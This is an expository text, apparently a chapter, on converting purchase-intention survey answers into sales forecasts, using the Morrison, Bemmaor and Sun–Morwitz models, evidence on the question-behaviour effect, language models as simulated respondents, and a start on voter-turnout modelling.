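For a product already on sale, a forecaster can use a conversion table instead of borrowed weights. To build it, she asks a panel of households about their purchase intentions, later asks them what they bought, and calculates the purchase rate for each answer. She then applies those rates to the answers in the next survey.

In the hypothetical town, 40 per cent of intenders and 7 per cent of other households bought a car. If the share of intenders rises from 10 to 14 per cent the following year, the forecast purchase rate is 0.14 × 40 + 0.86 × 7 = 11.6 per cent, up from 10.3. The share of intenders has risen by 40 per cent, but the forecast has risen by only 13 per cent because most buyers still come from households that say they don't intend to buy.

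The table requires answers and purchases from the same people. The Conference Board, an American business research group, asked roughly 3,000 households a month whether they planned to buy a car or a house, but it did not check later whether they had. A forecaster can compare the total number of planned purchases with the industry's sales figures, but she can't tell how many buyers had said no.

The forecaster must also decide how many rows the table of purchase rates should have. More rows keep more of the detail in the answers, but each rate is based on fewer people. If 40 per cent of a group buy, the standard error of that rate is about 2 percentage points with 500 people in the group and 11 with 20. Morwitz and Schmittlein found in 1992 that forecasts improved when they pooled all the intenders into one group and everyone else into another.

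The evidence since then is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues compared a two-row table with a more detailed one in several markets. For French cars, a ten-row table had errors about a sixth larger than the two-row table. For American wireless telephone subscriptions, the detailed table had errors 4 to 8 per cent smaller. Small groups of respondents can't fully explain why the detailed table did worse in France, because the French surveys had more than 2,000 respondents a year, while the wireless surveys had only 100 each.

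### Morrison's model

A conversion table shows that people who answer 10 on a 0–10 scale buy less often than their answer implies, but it doesn't show why. Morrison's 1979 model divides this gap between intentions and purchases into parts. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Morrison identified three threats to a forecast: people report their intentions with error, their intentions change after the survey, and the average answer may be too high or too low.

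The model starts with each person's true chance of buying, as it stands on the day of the survey. These chances follow a beta distribution across the population, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, alpha (α) and beta (β). The average chance is α/(α + β), and the larger the sum of the two numbers, the more alike people's chances are. With α = 1 and β = 4, the average is 20 per cent, about a third of people have a chance below 10 per cent, and about 6 per cent have a chance above one half.

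A person's stated answer is a noisy measure of her true chance of buying. The model assumes that answers follow a binomial distribution, as if a person with a 40 per cent chance tossed ten coins, each with a 40 per cent chance of heads, and reported the number of heads. She would say 4 about a quarter of the time, 2 or less about a sixth of the time, and 6 or more about a sixth of the time.

A forecaster who sees only the answer has to work backwards. For someone who answers x on a scale from 0 to n, the expected true chance is

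(α + x) / (α + β + n)

With α = 1, β = 4 and n = 10, a stated 10 implies a purchase probability of 11/15, or about 73 per cent, and a stated 0 implies 1/15, or about 7 per cent. The estimate for a stated 10 is well below 100 per cent because hardly anyone in this population is nearly certain to buy. Most people who say 10 have a fairly high chance of buying and happened to overstate it. Similarly, many of those who say 0 have a small chance of buying that they rounded down to 0.

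Intentions may then change before the person acts. In Morrison's model, everyone has the same probability, ρ (rho), of drawing a completely new true chance from the same beta distribution. The new draw averages 20 per cent whatever the person had said before. If ρ is 30 per cent, someone who said 10 has a final chance of

0.7 × 73.3% + 0.3 × 20% = 57.3%

and someone who said 0 has a final chance of 0.7 × 6.7% + 0.3 × 20% = 10.7%.

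These changes bring the two groups closer together but leave the total at 20 per cent, because as many people gain interest as lose it. If only 15 per cent of the population buys, Morrison attributes the missing 5 percentage points to systematic bias and subtracts the same amount from every group.

| Stated answer | People giving it | True chance on the day | After 30% redraw | After a 5-point bias |
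|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6% | 6.7% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 40.0% | 34.0% | 29.0% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 73.3% | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| Whole population | 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% |

A forecaster can estimate α and β from the survey alone. In this example the answers have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. If everyone had the same 20 per cent chance, the coin tosses would produce a variance of only 1.6, so the rest comes from differences between people. To estimate ρ and the bias, she also needs purchase data. Without any redrawing, people who say 10 should buy at a rate 66.7 percentage points higher than people who say 0. If the actual difference is 46.7 points, it is 70 per cent of the expected one, so ρ is 30 per cent.

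Because it needs purchase data, Armstrong and colleagues regard Morrison's model as a description of what happened, not a forecasting method. At Bemmaor's suggestion, they turned it into one by assuming that last year's bias will recur:

Share of buyers this year = average intention this year − last year's bias

If the average answer rises from 2 to 2.4, the forecast is 24 − 5 = 19 per cent. The rule fails when intentions are low and the bias is large. When Armstrong and colleagues applied it to the Conference Board's answers, they had to replace some negative forecasts with zero.

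The coin tosses are only a convenience, but researchers can test what they imply. If people answered the same question twice with no change in their true chances, the correlation between the two sets of answers should be n/(α + β + n), which is 0.67 in the example. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, asked people to rate new product ideas twice, and the answers were about as consistent as the model implies. This result is encouraging, but they describe the study as small-scale in their working paper, and it used a seven-point scale.

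The same formula gives implausible results when the scale changes. In this population the correlation would be 0.17 for a yes-or-no question and 0.95 for a percent-chance question, because the model treats a 0–100 scale as a hundred coin tosses. Offering people more numbers surely doesn't make their answers that much more reliable. A forecaster using a percent-chance question would do better to estimate the noise from repeated interviews than from the number of points on the scale.

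The model is also linear, so each extra point on the scale adds the same amount to the chance of buying. Sun and Morwitz, in their review of earlier models, report that Kalwani and Silk found a straight line for durable goods. For packaged goods the line had to bend, so using one straight line for groceries would give the wrong purchase rates for some groups.

### Bemmaor's bounds

In Morrison's model, people who intend to buy and people who don't are equally likely to change their minds. Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting behavior from intention-to-buy measures*, dropped this assumption. If intenders change their minds more often than non-intenders, the market loses more buyers than it gains, and the average intention overpredicts sales. If non-intenders change their minds more often, it underpredicts them. The average intention can therefore differ from sales even if nobody exaggerated.

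Armstrong and colleagues give the forecasting formula as

Share of buyers = m × [1 + (ρₙ − ρᵢ) × d × (1 − m)]

where m is the average true intention, ρₙ and ρᵢ are the probabilities that non-intenders and intenders redraw their intentions, and d measures how much people differ. With a beta distribution, d is 1/(α + β + 1), or one sixth in the example. If half of the intenders and a fifth of the non-intenders redraw, the forecast is

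20% × [1 + (0.2 − 0.5) × 1/6 × 0.8] = 19.2%

Even this large difference between the groups changes the total by less than a percentage point. The most extreme cases give Bemmaor's bounds: 17.3 per cent of the population buys if every intender redraws and no non-intender does, and 22.7 per cent buys in the opposite case. The bounds are the average intention plus or minus the variance of the true intentions, so they are narrow when most people have a similar chance of buying and wide when most people are nearly certain either to buy or not to buy.

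This range of about 5 points is much narrower than the 50 points Manski derived for a yes-or-no question, but it relies on stronger assumptions. Manski allowed any pattern of chances consistent with the answers. Bemmaor's bounds assume that the answers are right on average on the day of the survey, and that people who change their minds draw new intentions from the old distribution. A recession that lowers everyone's chance of buying violates the second assumption and can push sales below the lower bound.

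Bemmaor found that the bounds held for several data sets, except in what he called predictable cases, such as new products and business markets. With a new product, people tend to exaggerate their interest and many never come across it in a shop, so the average intention is too high even before anyone changes their mind. In business markets, the bounds could fail because the person who answers the survey may need someone else to approve the purchase. Bemmaor offered a modified model for new products. For an established product, a result outside the bounds means that changes of mind alone can't account for the error.

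### Dividing respondents before converting

All these methods give the same forecast for everyone who ticks the same answer. Yet a household with a ten-year-old car and a rising income may be much more likely to buy a car as planned than one with neither. Morwitz and Schmittlein therefore used information such as demographics to divide respondents into segments, and worked out purchase rates for each segment.

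Suppose 60 per cent of high-income intenders and 30 per cent of low-income intenders bought a car last year. The two groups were the same size, so the overall rate was 45 per cent. If only 200 of this year's 1,000 intenders have high incomes, the overall rate predicts 450 buyers, while the separate rates predict 360. If the groups had stayed equal, both methods would have predicted 450. Segmenting improves the forecast of total sales only when the mix changes, although it always helps a salesman decide whom to call.

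Morwitz and Schmittlein also got better forecasts from statistical methods that chose the segments by how well they separated buyers from non-buyers than from methods that grouped similar people together. Two groups can differ greatly in age and education but still buy cars at the same rate, and separating them then only makes the estimates of both rates less reliable.

Attitudes may be more useful than demographics for predicting which intenders will buy. Newberry, Klemz and Boshoff (2003), in *Managerial implications of predicting purchase behavior from purchase intentions*, studied restaurant customers who had all said they strongly intended to return. Those who did return had distinctly different attitudes from those who did not. This suggests that a few questions about attitudes could help to sort the intenders, but the difference was found after the event, so forecasters still need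 to test whether it predicts the behaviour of new customers.

### Sun and Morwitz's combined model

Sun and Morwitz's model of 2010 brings these ideas together and makes a separate forecast for each household. It has three linked parts.

One part estimates a household's true intention from characteristics such as income, occupation and the age of its current car. Another estimates how likely the household is to tick a particular answer whatever it truly intends. For a yes-or-no question, this gives

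Share who say yes = π + (1 − π) × T

where T is the share who truly intend to buy and π is the probability of saying yes regardless. Sun and Morwitz estimated π at 4.8 per cent on average for cars. In their sample 9.9 per cent of households said they would buy one within a year, so the formula puts true intentions at about 5.3 per cent. As it turned out, 5.0 per cent bought. A small tendency to say yes regardless can thus nearly double the number of apparent buyers when few people really intend to buy. Education reduced this tendency for both cars and computers.

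The remaining part predicts purchase from the household's true intention and any later changes in its circumstances. It also allows for unrecorded influences, such as a shop running out of stock, by letting intention and purchase be imperfectly correlated. The estimated correlation was 0.74 for cars and 0.54 for personal computers, which were still a new product at the time of the surveys. The model combines all three parts to forecast the probability that a household with given characteristics and a given answer will buy.

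Sun and Morwitz fitted the model to 2,000 households surveyed about cars in late 1988 and 3,315 surveyed about computers in January 1986. They forecast purchases by different samples surveyed a year later, without using data on what those households later bought. The table shows their total forecasts. The last column is a benchmark, calculated from their data, that assumes the same share of households will buy as in the year before.

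| | Said they would buy | Bought | Morrison | Bemmaor | Sun and Morwitz | Same rate as last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 1,000 households | 95 | 51 | 152 | 95 | 54 | 50 |
| Computers, 1,105 households | 250 | 136 | 138 | 159 | 142 | 135 |

For cars, the combined model was far more accurate than the two older ones. For computers, Morrison's model predicted the total slightly better. But repeating last year's purchase rate did better in both markets, so these results don't show that the combined model predicts totals well. Demand barely changed between the two surveys, which favoured last year's rate, so we can learn little about the models from this test.

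Morrison's forecast for cars is also suspiciously bad. It predicts 152 buyers, although only 95 households said they would buy and, a year earlier, far fewer had bought than said they would. Simply subtracting last year's bias from this year's intentions would have predicted 47 car buyers and about 148 computer buyers. The failure on cars may therefore have more to do with how Sun and Morwitz fitted Morrison's model to yes-or-no answers than with his account of why people don't do what they say.

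The gains are more convincing within the groups. Of the 82 households that said they would buy a computer within six months, the combined model predicted that 53 would do so, 9 would buy in the following six months and 20 would not buy. The actual numbers were 51, 8 and 23. Morrison's and Bemmaor's models gave only a total for the whole year, so they could not separate early buyers from late ones, as a manufacturer needs to do when planning production for the spring.

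It is less clear how well the model picks out individual buyers. Sun and Morwitz report that it predicted correctly for 91 per cent of car intenders, compared with 69 per cent for Morrison's model. For people who said they would not buy a car, they report 93 per cent. But only 9 of those 905 households bought one, so predicting "no" for all of them would have been right 99 per cent of the time. The 93 per cent also doesn't match the model's own forecast of 11 buyers in this group. Even if all 11 predictions were wrong and it missed all 9 actual buyers, it would have made 20 mistakes and been right for 98 per cent. Sun and Morwitz may have calculated the percentage differently, but as it stands it is weak evidence that the model beats a simple guess.

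Comparing versions of the model that each lack one part shows that information about purchases and the correction for overstated intentions improved the fit most. Changes in circumstances helped less, but the data contained little information about them. For computers, Sun and Morwitz knew only whether a household had since bought a car or changed its housing, and for cars they had no such information. Neither dataset included prices or promotions, which could affect sales across a whole market.

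Sun and Morwitz also tried to forecast without any past purchases. They assumed that household characteristics affect purchases exactly as they affect intentions, and they took a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and purchases from a review of earlier research. The resulting forecasts of 56 car buyers and 150 computer buyers were worse than those made with past purchases, but the predictions for individuals were still closer than those of the older models. However, they had tried several correlations between 0.15 and 0.92 and reported the results for 0.53 because it predicted best in both markets. A firm launching a product has no purchases to test correlations against, so they recommend that it run a small pilot or fit the model to a closely related product.

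### Whether the old conversion still holds

Every method here takes a relationship between answers and purchases from one set of people and products and applies it to another. Borrowed weights work only if the new product resembles the old ones, and a conversion table works only if last year's purchase rates hold this year. Morrison's correction requires a constant bias, and the combined model requires dozens of estimated numbers to stay roughly the same. A more detailed model can account for a change in the mix of households, but not for a bank crisis that makes every household less likely to buy.

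The wording of the question also has to stay the same, because the purchase rates depend on how loosely it is worded. A table fitted to "Do you definitely plan to buy?" will give the wrong forecast if the next survey uses "Might you buy?", even if demand has not changed.

For an existing product, a forecaster can test the assumption on past years. She fits the table to the first year's answers and purchases, forecasts the second year from its answers alone, then refits the table to forecast the third, and repeats this for each later year. For each forecast, she records the signed bias and compares the error with that of repeating the last purchase rate. If she has individual records, she can also compare the forecast's Brier score with that of assigning everyone the base rate. The table must not include purchases from the forecast year, or she will be measuring how well it fits data it already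 contains.

A firm launching a new product can do the same with its earlier launches, leaving out one at a time. Suppose it has launched five products, and the shares of "definitely" answers that led to a purchase were 30, 45, 50, 55 and 70 per cent. The firm could use the average, 50 per cent, as the weight for its sixth product. If it predicts each earlier product's rate from the average of the other four, it misses by 12.5 points on average, and by 25 points for the lowest and the highest. The forecast for the sixth product should allow for errors of this size, however many people the firm interviews.

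The firm can also check the forecast against early purchases. If the table implies that 20 per cent of intenders will buy within three months, the firm can call 400 of them at that point and ask whether they have bought. If the forecast is right, sampling error would usually leave the result between 16 and 24 per cent. A result of 14 per cent would therefore be a good reason to cut the forecast, although some of the missing buyers may only be late. In Sun and Morwitz's computer sample, 8 of the 59 buyers who had said "within six months" bought in the second half of the year.

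All of these tests use people who have answered a survey, but most people in the market being forecast have not. That matters if being asked makes people more likely to do what they said. Research by Chandon and colleagues, summarised on the website MarketingProfs, found that studies which measure intentions and purchases in the same sample overestimate how closely the two are related. A forecaster can check for this by comparing her panel's purchases with those of similar households that were not surveyed.

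The result of a test also depends on the years chosen. A conversion table for the American government surveys would probably have passed a test on the surveys' early years, when plans and purchases still moved together. A forecaster who wants to know whether her table will work in a downturn should therefore test it on a year when sales fell.

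## How well purchase intentions have predicted sales, and how asking changes them

Researchers usually measure the link between intentions and behaviour as a correlation, which is 0 if people who say yes are no more likely to act than anyone else and 1 if the answers predict everyone's behaviour exactly. Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (1988), in *The Theory of Reasoned Action*, averaged the correlations from 87 studies, giving more weight to larger samples, and got 0.53. The correlations varied widely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.15 to 0.92. Simply Psychology's *Theory of Reasoned Action* puts the usual figure between 0.53 and 0.62. The theory holds that people's attitudes and the expectations of others shape their intentions, which shape what they do. Many of the behaviours that researchers used to test it had nothing to do with shopping.

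A correlation of 0.53 means that intentions explain only 28 per cent of the variance in behaviour, but honest answers may not be able to do much better. The correlation is about 0.56 in the 1970 fertility survey, whose answers separated the women well, and only 0.49 in the earlier example where every household reported its exact chance of buying a car.

The correlation also ignores signed bias. It would stay the same if every household overstated its chance of buying by 20 percentage points.

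Some of the measured link between intentions and behaviour may come from relying on people's own reports of what they did. Armitage and Conner, in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, combined 185 studies of a later version of the theory, which adds people's sense of how much control they have over the behaviour. The theory explained 27 per cent of the variance in behaviour overall. It explained 11 percentage points more when people reported their own behaviour than when researchers observed it or used objective records. Someone who said in January that she would exercise may wrongly remember in June that she did. This is probably a smaller problem for cars, because few people forget buying one, but it could matter for snacks or restaurant meals.

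### Where intentions predict best

The range, 0.15 to 0.92, is so wide that the average gives a forecaster little idea of what to expect for her own product. In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997) looked for the conditions that make intentions more or less accurate. The table lists the differences they reported in the version published in 2007.

| Intentions predict better | Intentions predict worse |
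|---|---|
| Existing products | New products |
| Durable goods | Non-durable goods |
| Short periods | Long periods |
| Questions about a specific brand or model | Questions about a product category |
| Trial (whether people buy at all) | Total sales |
| Respondents compare several products | Respondents rate one product alone |

Whether people will try a product is easier to predict than its total sales because intention questions usually cover only whether someone will buy, not how much. A household can correctly say it will try a new cereal and then buy one packet or thirty. Questions about a specific model may predict purchases better because someone who can name the model has already done some planning.

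Habit helps to explain the weaker results for non-durable goods. In *Purchase and Consumption Habits*, Ji and Wood (2007) tracked how often people bought fast food, watched television news and took the bus. As they expected, people with strong habits repeated them whatever they said they intended. Someone who means to give up fast food may still stop at the usual place on the way home from work. For habitual purchases, a forecaster would do better to ask people how often they bought the product last month than what they intend to buy.

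New products have the opposite problem, because nobody has a habit of buying them or any experience with them. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) compared really new products with improved versions of familiar ones. Fewer people formed long-term intentions to buy the really new products, and those who did followed through less often. The gap in follow-through widened with time after the survey. People who intended to buy an improved product were also more likely to have made a concrete plan to buy it. Purchase rates from the launch of an upgrade may therefore be too high for forecasting sales of an unfamiliar product, especially a year ahead.

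In Juster's experiment, questions about the next 12 or 24 months predicted purchases better than a question about the next six. This doesn't contradict the advantage of short periods, because Juster counted purchases over the same six months in every case. His result concerns which period to name in the question, and it doesn't show that people predict distant purchases better than near ones.

These conditions also overlap. Cars are durable, familiar and expensive, so a high correlation between intentions and purchases of cars doesn't show which of these qualities matters. Intentions tend to predict sales best for established products, whose makers already have years of sales figures.

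### Against a forecast from past sales

An intention survey is worth paying for only if it forecasts sales better than repeating last year's figure, which costs a firm with past sales records almost nothing. Most early research never made this comparison. Lee, Elango and Schnaars made it in 1997, using the Conference Board's surveys of plans to buy cars and houses. They found that past sales gave better forecasts, and that there was very little support for using buying intentions to forecast sales of durable goods.

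Armstrong and colleagues tested intentions again with data from four markets where they expected them to be useful. Three were car markets, in France from 1978 to 1987 and in the United States from 1961 to 1965 and from 1987 to 1989. The fourth was American wireless telephone service from 1993 to 1996, when it was still fairly new. Separate groups of 100 people said how likely they were to subscribe within two, three, six or twelve months.

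They compared simple extrapolation with four ways of converting intentions: a detailed conversion table, a table with only two rows, the average intention minus last year's bias, and Bemmaor's model. For cars, where they found no clear trend, they extrapolated by repeating the last purchase rate. For wireless service, which was growing, they added half of the past growth rate. They also averaged the forecasts from the intention methods into a combined forecast.

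The table shows each method's average error as a fraction of the error from assuming no change, so lower numbers are better.

| Market and period forecast | Number of forecasts | Extrapolation | Intention methods, best to worst | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1987–89, 6 months | 3 | 1.00 | 0.48–0.91 | 0.57 |
| US cars, 1961–65, 12 months | 4 | 1.00 | all 0.67 | 0.67 |
| French cars, 14 months | 10 | 1.00 | 0.73–0.97 | 0.74 |
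| Wireless, two-monthly | 24 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.66 |
| Wireless, quarterly | 12 | 0.96 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.64 |
| Wireless, half-yearly | 8 | 0.97 | 0.57–0.66 | 0.59 |
| Wireless, yearly | 4 | 0.97 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.74 |

Every intention method beat extrapolation in every row, and the combined forecast cut the error by about a third on average. Bemmaor's model was the most accurate or tied for most accurate each time, and did slightly better than the combination, but Armstrong and colleagues say they had no reason to expect this beforehand. A forecaster who doesn't know which method will be most accurate can still get most of the benefit by averaging their forecasts.

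The reduction in error is modest in practice because extrapolation was already accurate. About 20 per cent of the French panel bought a car each year, and forecasts that assumed last year's rate would repeat were off by an average of 0.66 percentage points, or 3.3 per cent of the cars bought. The combined forecast would have been off by about 2.4 per cent. A firm also has to wait six months or a year for the purchase data it needs to build its first conversion table.

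Armstrong and colleagues then tried to find out why their result contradicted the earlier one. They applied the methods of Lee, Elango and Schnaars to their own data, and intentions still gave better forecasts than past sales. When they applied one of their own methods to the Conference Board data, past sales gave better forecasts for all six types of car and house purchase, even after they allowed for seasonal differences. So the disagreement came from the data. The Conference Board offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers, and its monthly sample of about 3,000 households was small for such rare purchases. If 5 per cent of households plan to buy something, the standard error in a sample that size is 0.4 percentage points, or 8 per cent of the figure.

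The Conference Board did not follow up its respondents, whereas Armstrong and colleagues took intentions and purchases from the same people. They thought the type of sampling might explain the conflicting results, and the French data suggest how. If exactly 20 per cent of all French households bought a car every year, the share of buyers in two random samples of 2,500 households would still differ by about 0.9 percentage points on average. The actual year-to-year changes averaged only 0.66 points. The methods may therefore have been judged largely on how well they predicted which households happened to be on the panel.

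That comparison unfairly favours intentions. Suppose one year's panel happens to include an extra 30 households with failing cars. More people on the panel will say they plan to buy, and more will buy, so the intention forecast will look accurate while extrapolation misses the rise. But the French car market hasn't changed, so a manufacturer who increased production would be making a mistake.

The American panel of 1987–89 had at least 124,000 respondents in each period, so this kind of luck can't explain its results, but it produced only three forecasts. For wireless service, Armstrong and colleagues checked the forecasts against subscriptions in a different sample of households and against a firm's figures for the whole market. Intentions still beat extrapolation, which is the best evidence in their favour. However, extrapolation's error in the wireless figures is oddly small, at only 6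 to 8 per cent of the number of subscribers. If about 20 people in each sample of 100 subscribed, chance alone would usually make two samples differ by four or five subscribers, which is more than 20 per cent.

None of these tests covered new products or individual brands. Armstrong and colleagues suggest giving intentions more weight when big changes are likely and people know enough about their own future behaviour. That is reasonable, since forecasters can't predict a turning point by extrapolation, although the Census Bureau's survey also failed to predict the one in 1969.

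### How a question changes what people buy

Purchases can also match intentions in a panel because the survey has changed what its members do. Sherman (1980) found a large effect of this kind in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*. He asked people by telephone whether they would spend a few hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked, and about 48 per cent said they would. When a different caller later made the request, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with only about 4 per cent of those who had not.

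The share of people who predicted they would help was 17 percentage points higher than the share of them who did, and 44 points higher than the share who helped among people who had not been asked to predict. Making the prediction apparently led many people to help, which made the predictions look much more accurate than they would otherwise have been.

The question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about a behaviour changes how likely they are to do it, also occurs with expensive purchases. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, used a panel of more than 40,000 households to compare those that had answered a question about buying intentions with those that had not. Answering once raised the rate of car purchases over the next six months by more than a third, and the rate of computer purchases by a little under a fifth. Few households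 buy a car in any six months, so the rise for cars was only about one percentage point. But a manufacturer that projected the surveyed households' purchases onto the whole country would still have overestimated car sales by about a third.

Repeated questions, by contrast, made households that said they were unlikely to buy even less likely to do so. Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product.

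One explanation for why asking about a purchase changes behaviour is that the question brings people's existing attitudes to mind, making them more likely to act on them. Fitzsimons and Morwitz found in 1996 that even a general question about buying a car affected which brand people chose. Car owners became more likely to buy the brand they already had, while first-time buyers became more likely to buy a brand with a large market share. Janiszewski and Chandon proposed in 2007 that answering a question about a purchase involves some of the same thinking as deciding to make it, which makes the later decision easier. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, a survey can change the behaviour it is meant to forecast.

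### What an unasked control group shows

Asking people whether they intend to buy can change the total number of purchases, and it can also strengthen the link between intentions and purchases. If asking leads likely buyers to buy more and unlikely buyers to buy less, the total may hardly change while the answers look far more accurate. A forecaster who compares only the totals will miss this effect.

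A researcher can't directly correlate intentions with purchases among people she didn't survey, because she doesn't know what they intended. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005), in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, solved this by estimating what those people would have said. MarketingProfs summarises the procedure as three regressions. Researchers first use the survey to estimate how intentions depend on things they know about everyone, such as demographics and past purchases. They then use that relationship to predict intentions for both the surveyed and unsurveyed groups. Finally, they measure how closely the predicted intentions match purchases in each group.

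For example, suppose a forecaster surveys a random half of a population. In both halves, 50 per cent of households have an old car. In the survey, households with an old car are much more likely to say they will buy, so she assigns them a higher predicted intention. The purchase rates turn out as follows.

| | Old car | Newer car | All households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Not surveyed | 14% | 5% | 9.5% |
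| Effect of the survey | +6 points | −1 point | +2.5 points |

The survey raised total purchases by 2.5 percentage points. It also widened the gap between the two kinds of household from 9 to 16 percentage points, which raised the correlation between predicted intention and purchase from 0.15 to 0.25.

Both changes distort a forecast for people who never took the survey. If 60 per cent of households in the market have an old car next year, the rates from the surveyed half imply that 13.6 per cent will buy, while those from the unsurveyed half imply 10.4 per cent. In a market of a million households, the two forecasts differ by 32,000 cars.

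Chandon and his colleagues applied their method in three large field studies and found that the correlation between predicted intentions and purchases was, on average, 58 per cent higher among surveyed consumers than among similar consumers who had not been surveyed. If the average correlation of 0.53 from the 87 studies were inflated by the same proportion, the correlation without a survey would be about 0.34, and intentions would explain 11 per cent of the variance in behaviour instead of 28. These figures are rough, because many of the 87 studies weren't about purchases and the effect of being surveyed probably varies between behaviours.

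The method's predicted intentions reflect only what a person's background reveals, so they miss households that have just decided to buy for other reasons. The method also requires the surveyed and control groups to be alike at the start. Random selection makes them alike, but refusals can make them differ. If 1,000 people receive the survey and 400 answer, comparing those 400 with the control group mixes the effect of the questions with non-response bias. The researcher can avoid this by comparing everyone she tried to survey with the control group, although the 600 who never answered will then dilute the measured effect.

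The forecaster also needs purchase records for a control group of people she hasn't surveyed. An online grocer has these records, but a car maker may have to wait until the forecast period ends and then ask the control group what they bought. Asking then can't affect the purchases being forecast, but she can't use the same households as an unasked control group next time.

Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz studied customers of an online grocer in 2004 and found that asking them about future purchases brought them back sooner, but the effect on repeat purchases faded quickly after about three months. A panel might therefore overstate sales in the quarter after the survey and be more accurate later in the year.

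### The same experiment with voters

Voting should be a favourable case for the question-behaviour effect, because most people think they ought to vote and few will tell an interviewer that they won't. Turnout records are also public in the United States, so researchers can check what people did without asking them.

For *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People If They Expect to Vote* (1987), Greenwald, Carnot, Beach and Young telephoned students shortly before the 1984 presidential election and asked some of them to predict whether they would vote. All of those asked said yes, and 86.7 per cent of them voted, compared with 61.5 per cent of the others. The difference of 25 percentage points is surprisingly large for one short question, and with only around 30 students in each group, its margin of error is more than 20 points.

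But when Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the experiment with a much larger sample in *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout* (2003), they found no evidence that predictions raised turnout. In 2010 Nickerson and Rogers reported an experiment with about 287,000 people before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania, in which asking people whether they intended to vote had no clear effect. When callers also asked what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand, turnout rose by about 4 percentage points among the people reached. Those extra questions get people to make a plan, which an ordinary poll does not do.

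Reviews of all the research find that asking has a small effect on average. The table gives results from three of them. They measure the effect by the standardised difference, which is the gap between the asked and unasked groups divided by how much people normally vary. The last column converts this into a rough purchase rate for something that 10 per cent of people would otherwise buy.

| Review | Behaviours covered | Standardised difference | Rate if 10% would otherwise act |
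|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015 | Health | 0.09 | about 12% |
| Wilding and colleagues, 2016 | All kinds | 0.14 | about 13% |
| Wood and colleagues, 2016 | All kinds | 0.24 | about 15% |

The highest figure, 0.24, comes from a review of 116 published tests. It is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. The failed replications on voting are further evidence of this. But even an increase from 10 to 12 per cent would cause a serious error for a firm deciding how much to produce, and an average across flossing, blood donation and car buying can't show how large the effect will be in a particular survey. A forecaster with access to purchase records can measure the effect by leaving a random part of her sample unasked. A pollster who asks only the usual question about voting has less reason to worry that the poll is raising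 turnout.

### Language models in place of respondents

Some market researchers now put purchase-intention questions to a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of writing to generate text, instead of to people, which avoids the question-behaviour effect. They describe an imaginary customer to the model, show it a product and ask how likely that customer is to buy. This costs far less than a consumer panel. Judging whether the answers can help forecast sales requires knowing whether the researchers checked them against what people bought or only against what people said.

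In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers with those from 57 earlier surveys of personal care products, in which about 9,300 people had rated their purchase intentions on a five-point scale. When asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models gave answers that bunched around the middle far more than people's did. The researchers therefore asked the models for a short written reaction instead, and used software to measure how close its meaning was to a sample statement for each point on the scale. A reaction closest to "probably will buy" counted mostly towards that answer.

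This produced a much more realistic spread of answers. The models' average ratings also tracked the differences between products about 90 per cent as well as a second sample of people would have. That may be accurate enough for a firm choosing the most promising of ten toothpaste ideas.

A model that reproduced a purchase intention survey perfectly would also reproduce its errors, so matching survey answers is not enough to forecast sales. Simulated answers, like real ones, need weights to convert them into expected purchases. A firm can't learn those weights by following up simulated respondents, because they don't buy anything, so it would have to compare the simulated answers with sales from earlier launches. It should use only products launched after the model's training data ends, because the data may otherwise include reviews or news reports that reveal which products succeeded.

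Predicting individuals is harder than reproducing the average. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, gave a model each person's answers to a long questionnaire and used it to predict that person's responses in 19 further studies. The predictions correlated with the real responses at only about 0.2 on average. The study again compared predictions with people's responses in studies, not with sales.

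In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could predict customers' next actions, such as a search, a click or a purchase, in 31,865 real sessions from an online shop. Models given only instructions got about 12 per cent of the actions exactly right. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on other customers' sessions got about 17 per cent, and it was also better at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. Because these tests began after the customer had started shopping, they don't show whether a model could forecast how many people will buy a product next year.

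## Predicting who will vote

An election forecaster has to predict whether each person will vote and, if so, for whom, whereas a forecaster of car sales has to predict only whether each household will buy. If one candidate's supporters are more likely to vote than the other's, a mistake about turnout also distorts the forecast of each candidate's share of the vote.

Suppose 1,000 adults are evenly split, 500 for candidate A and 500 for candidate B. If 60 per cent of A's supporters vote and 50 per cent of B's do, A wins by 300 votes to 250, a lead of nine percentage points. A poll of all adults would have shown a tie, even if everyone answered honestly and nobody changed their mind. If a pollster correctly expects 60 per cent of A's supporters to vote but expects 55 per cent of B's, she predicts a lead of only four points. In general,

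A's share of the vote = Σ (pᵢ × aᵢ) / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that person i votes and aᵢ is the probability that she chooses A if she does. Walsh, Dolfin and DiNardo (2009), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Pre-Election Polling*, point out that even perfect sampling would measure only people's opinions. The pollster still needs a model of who votes.

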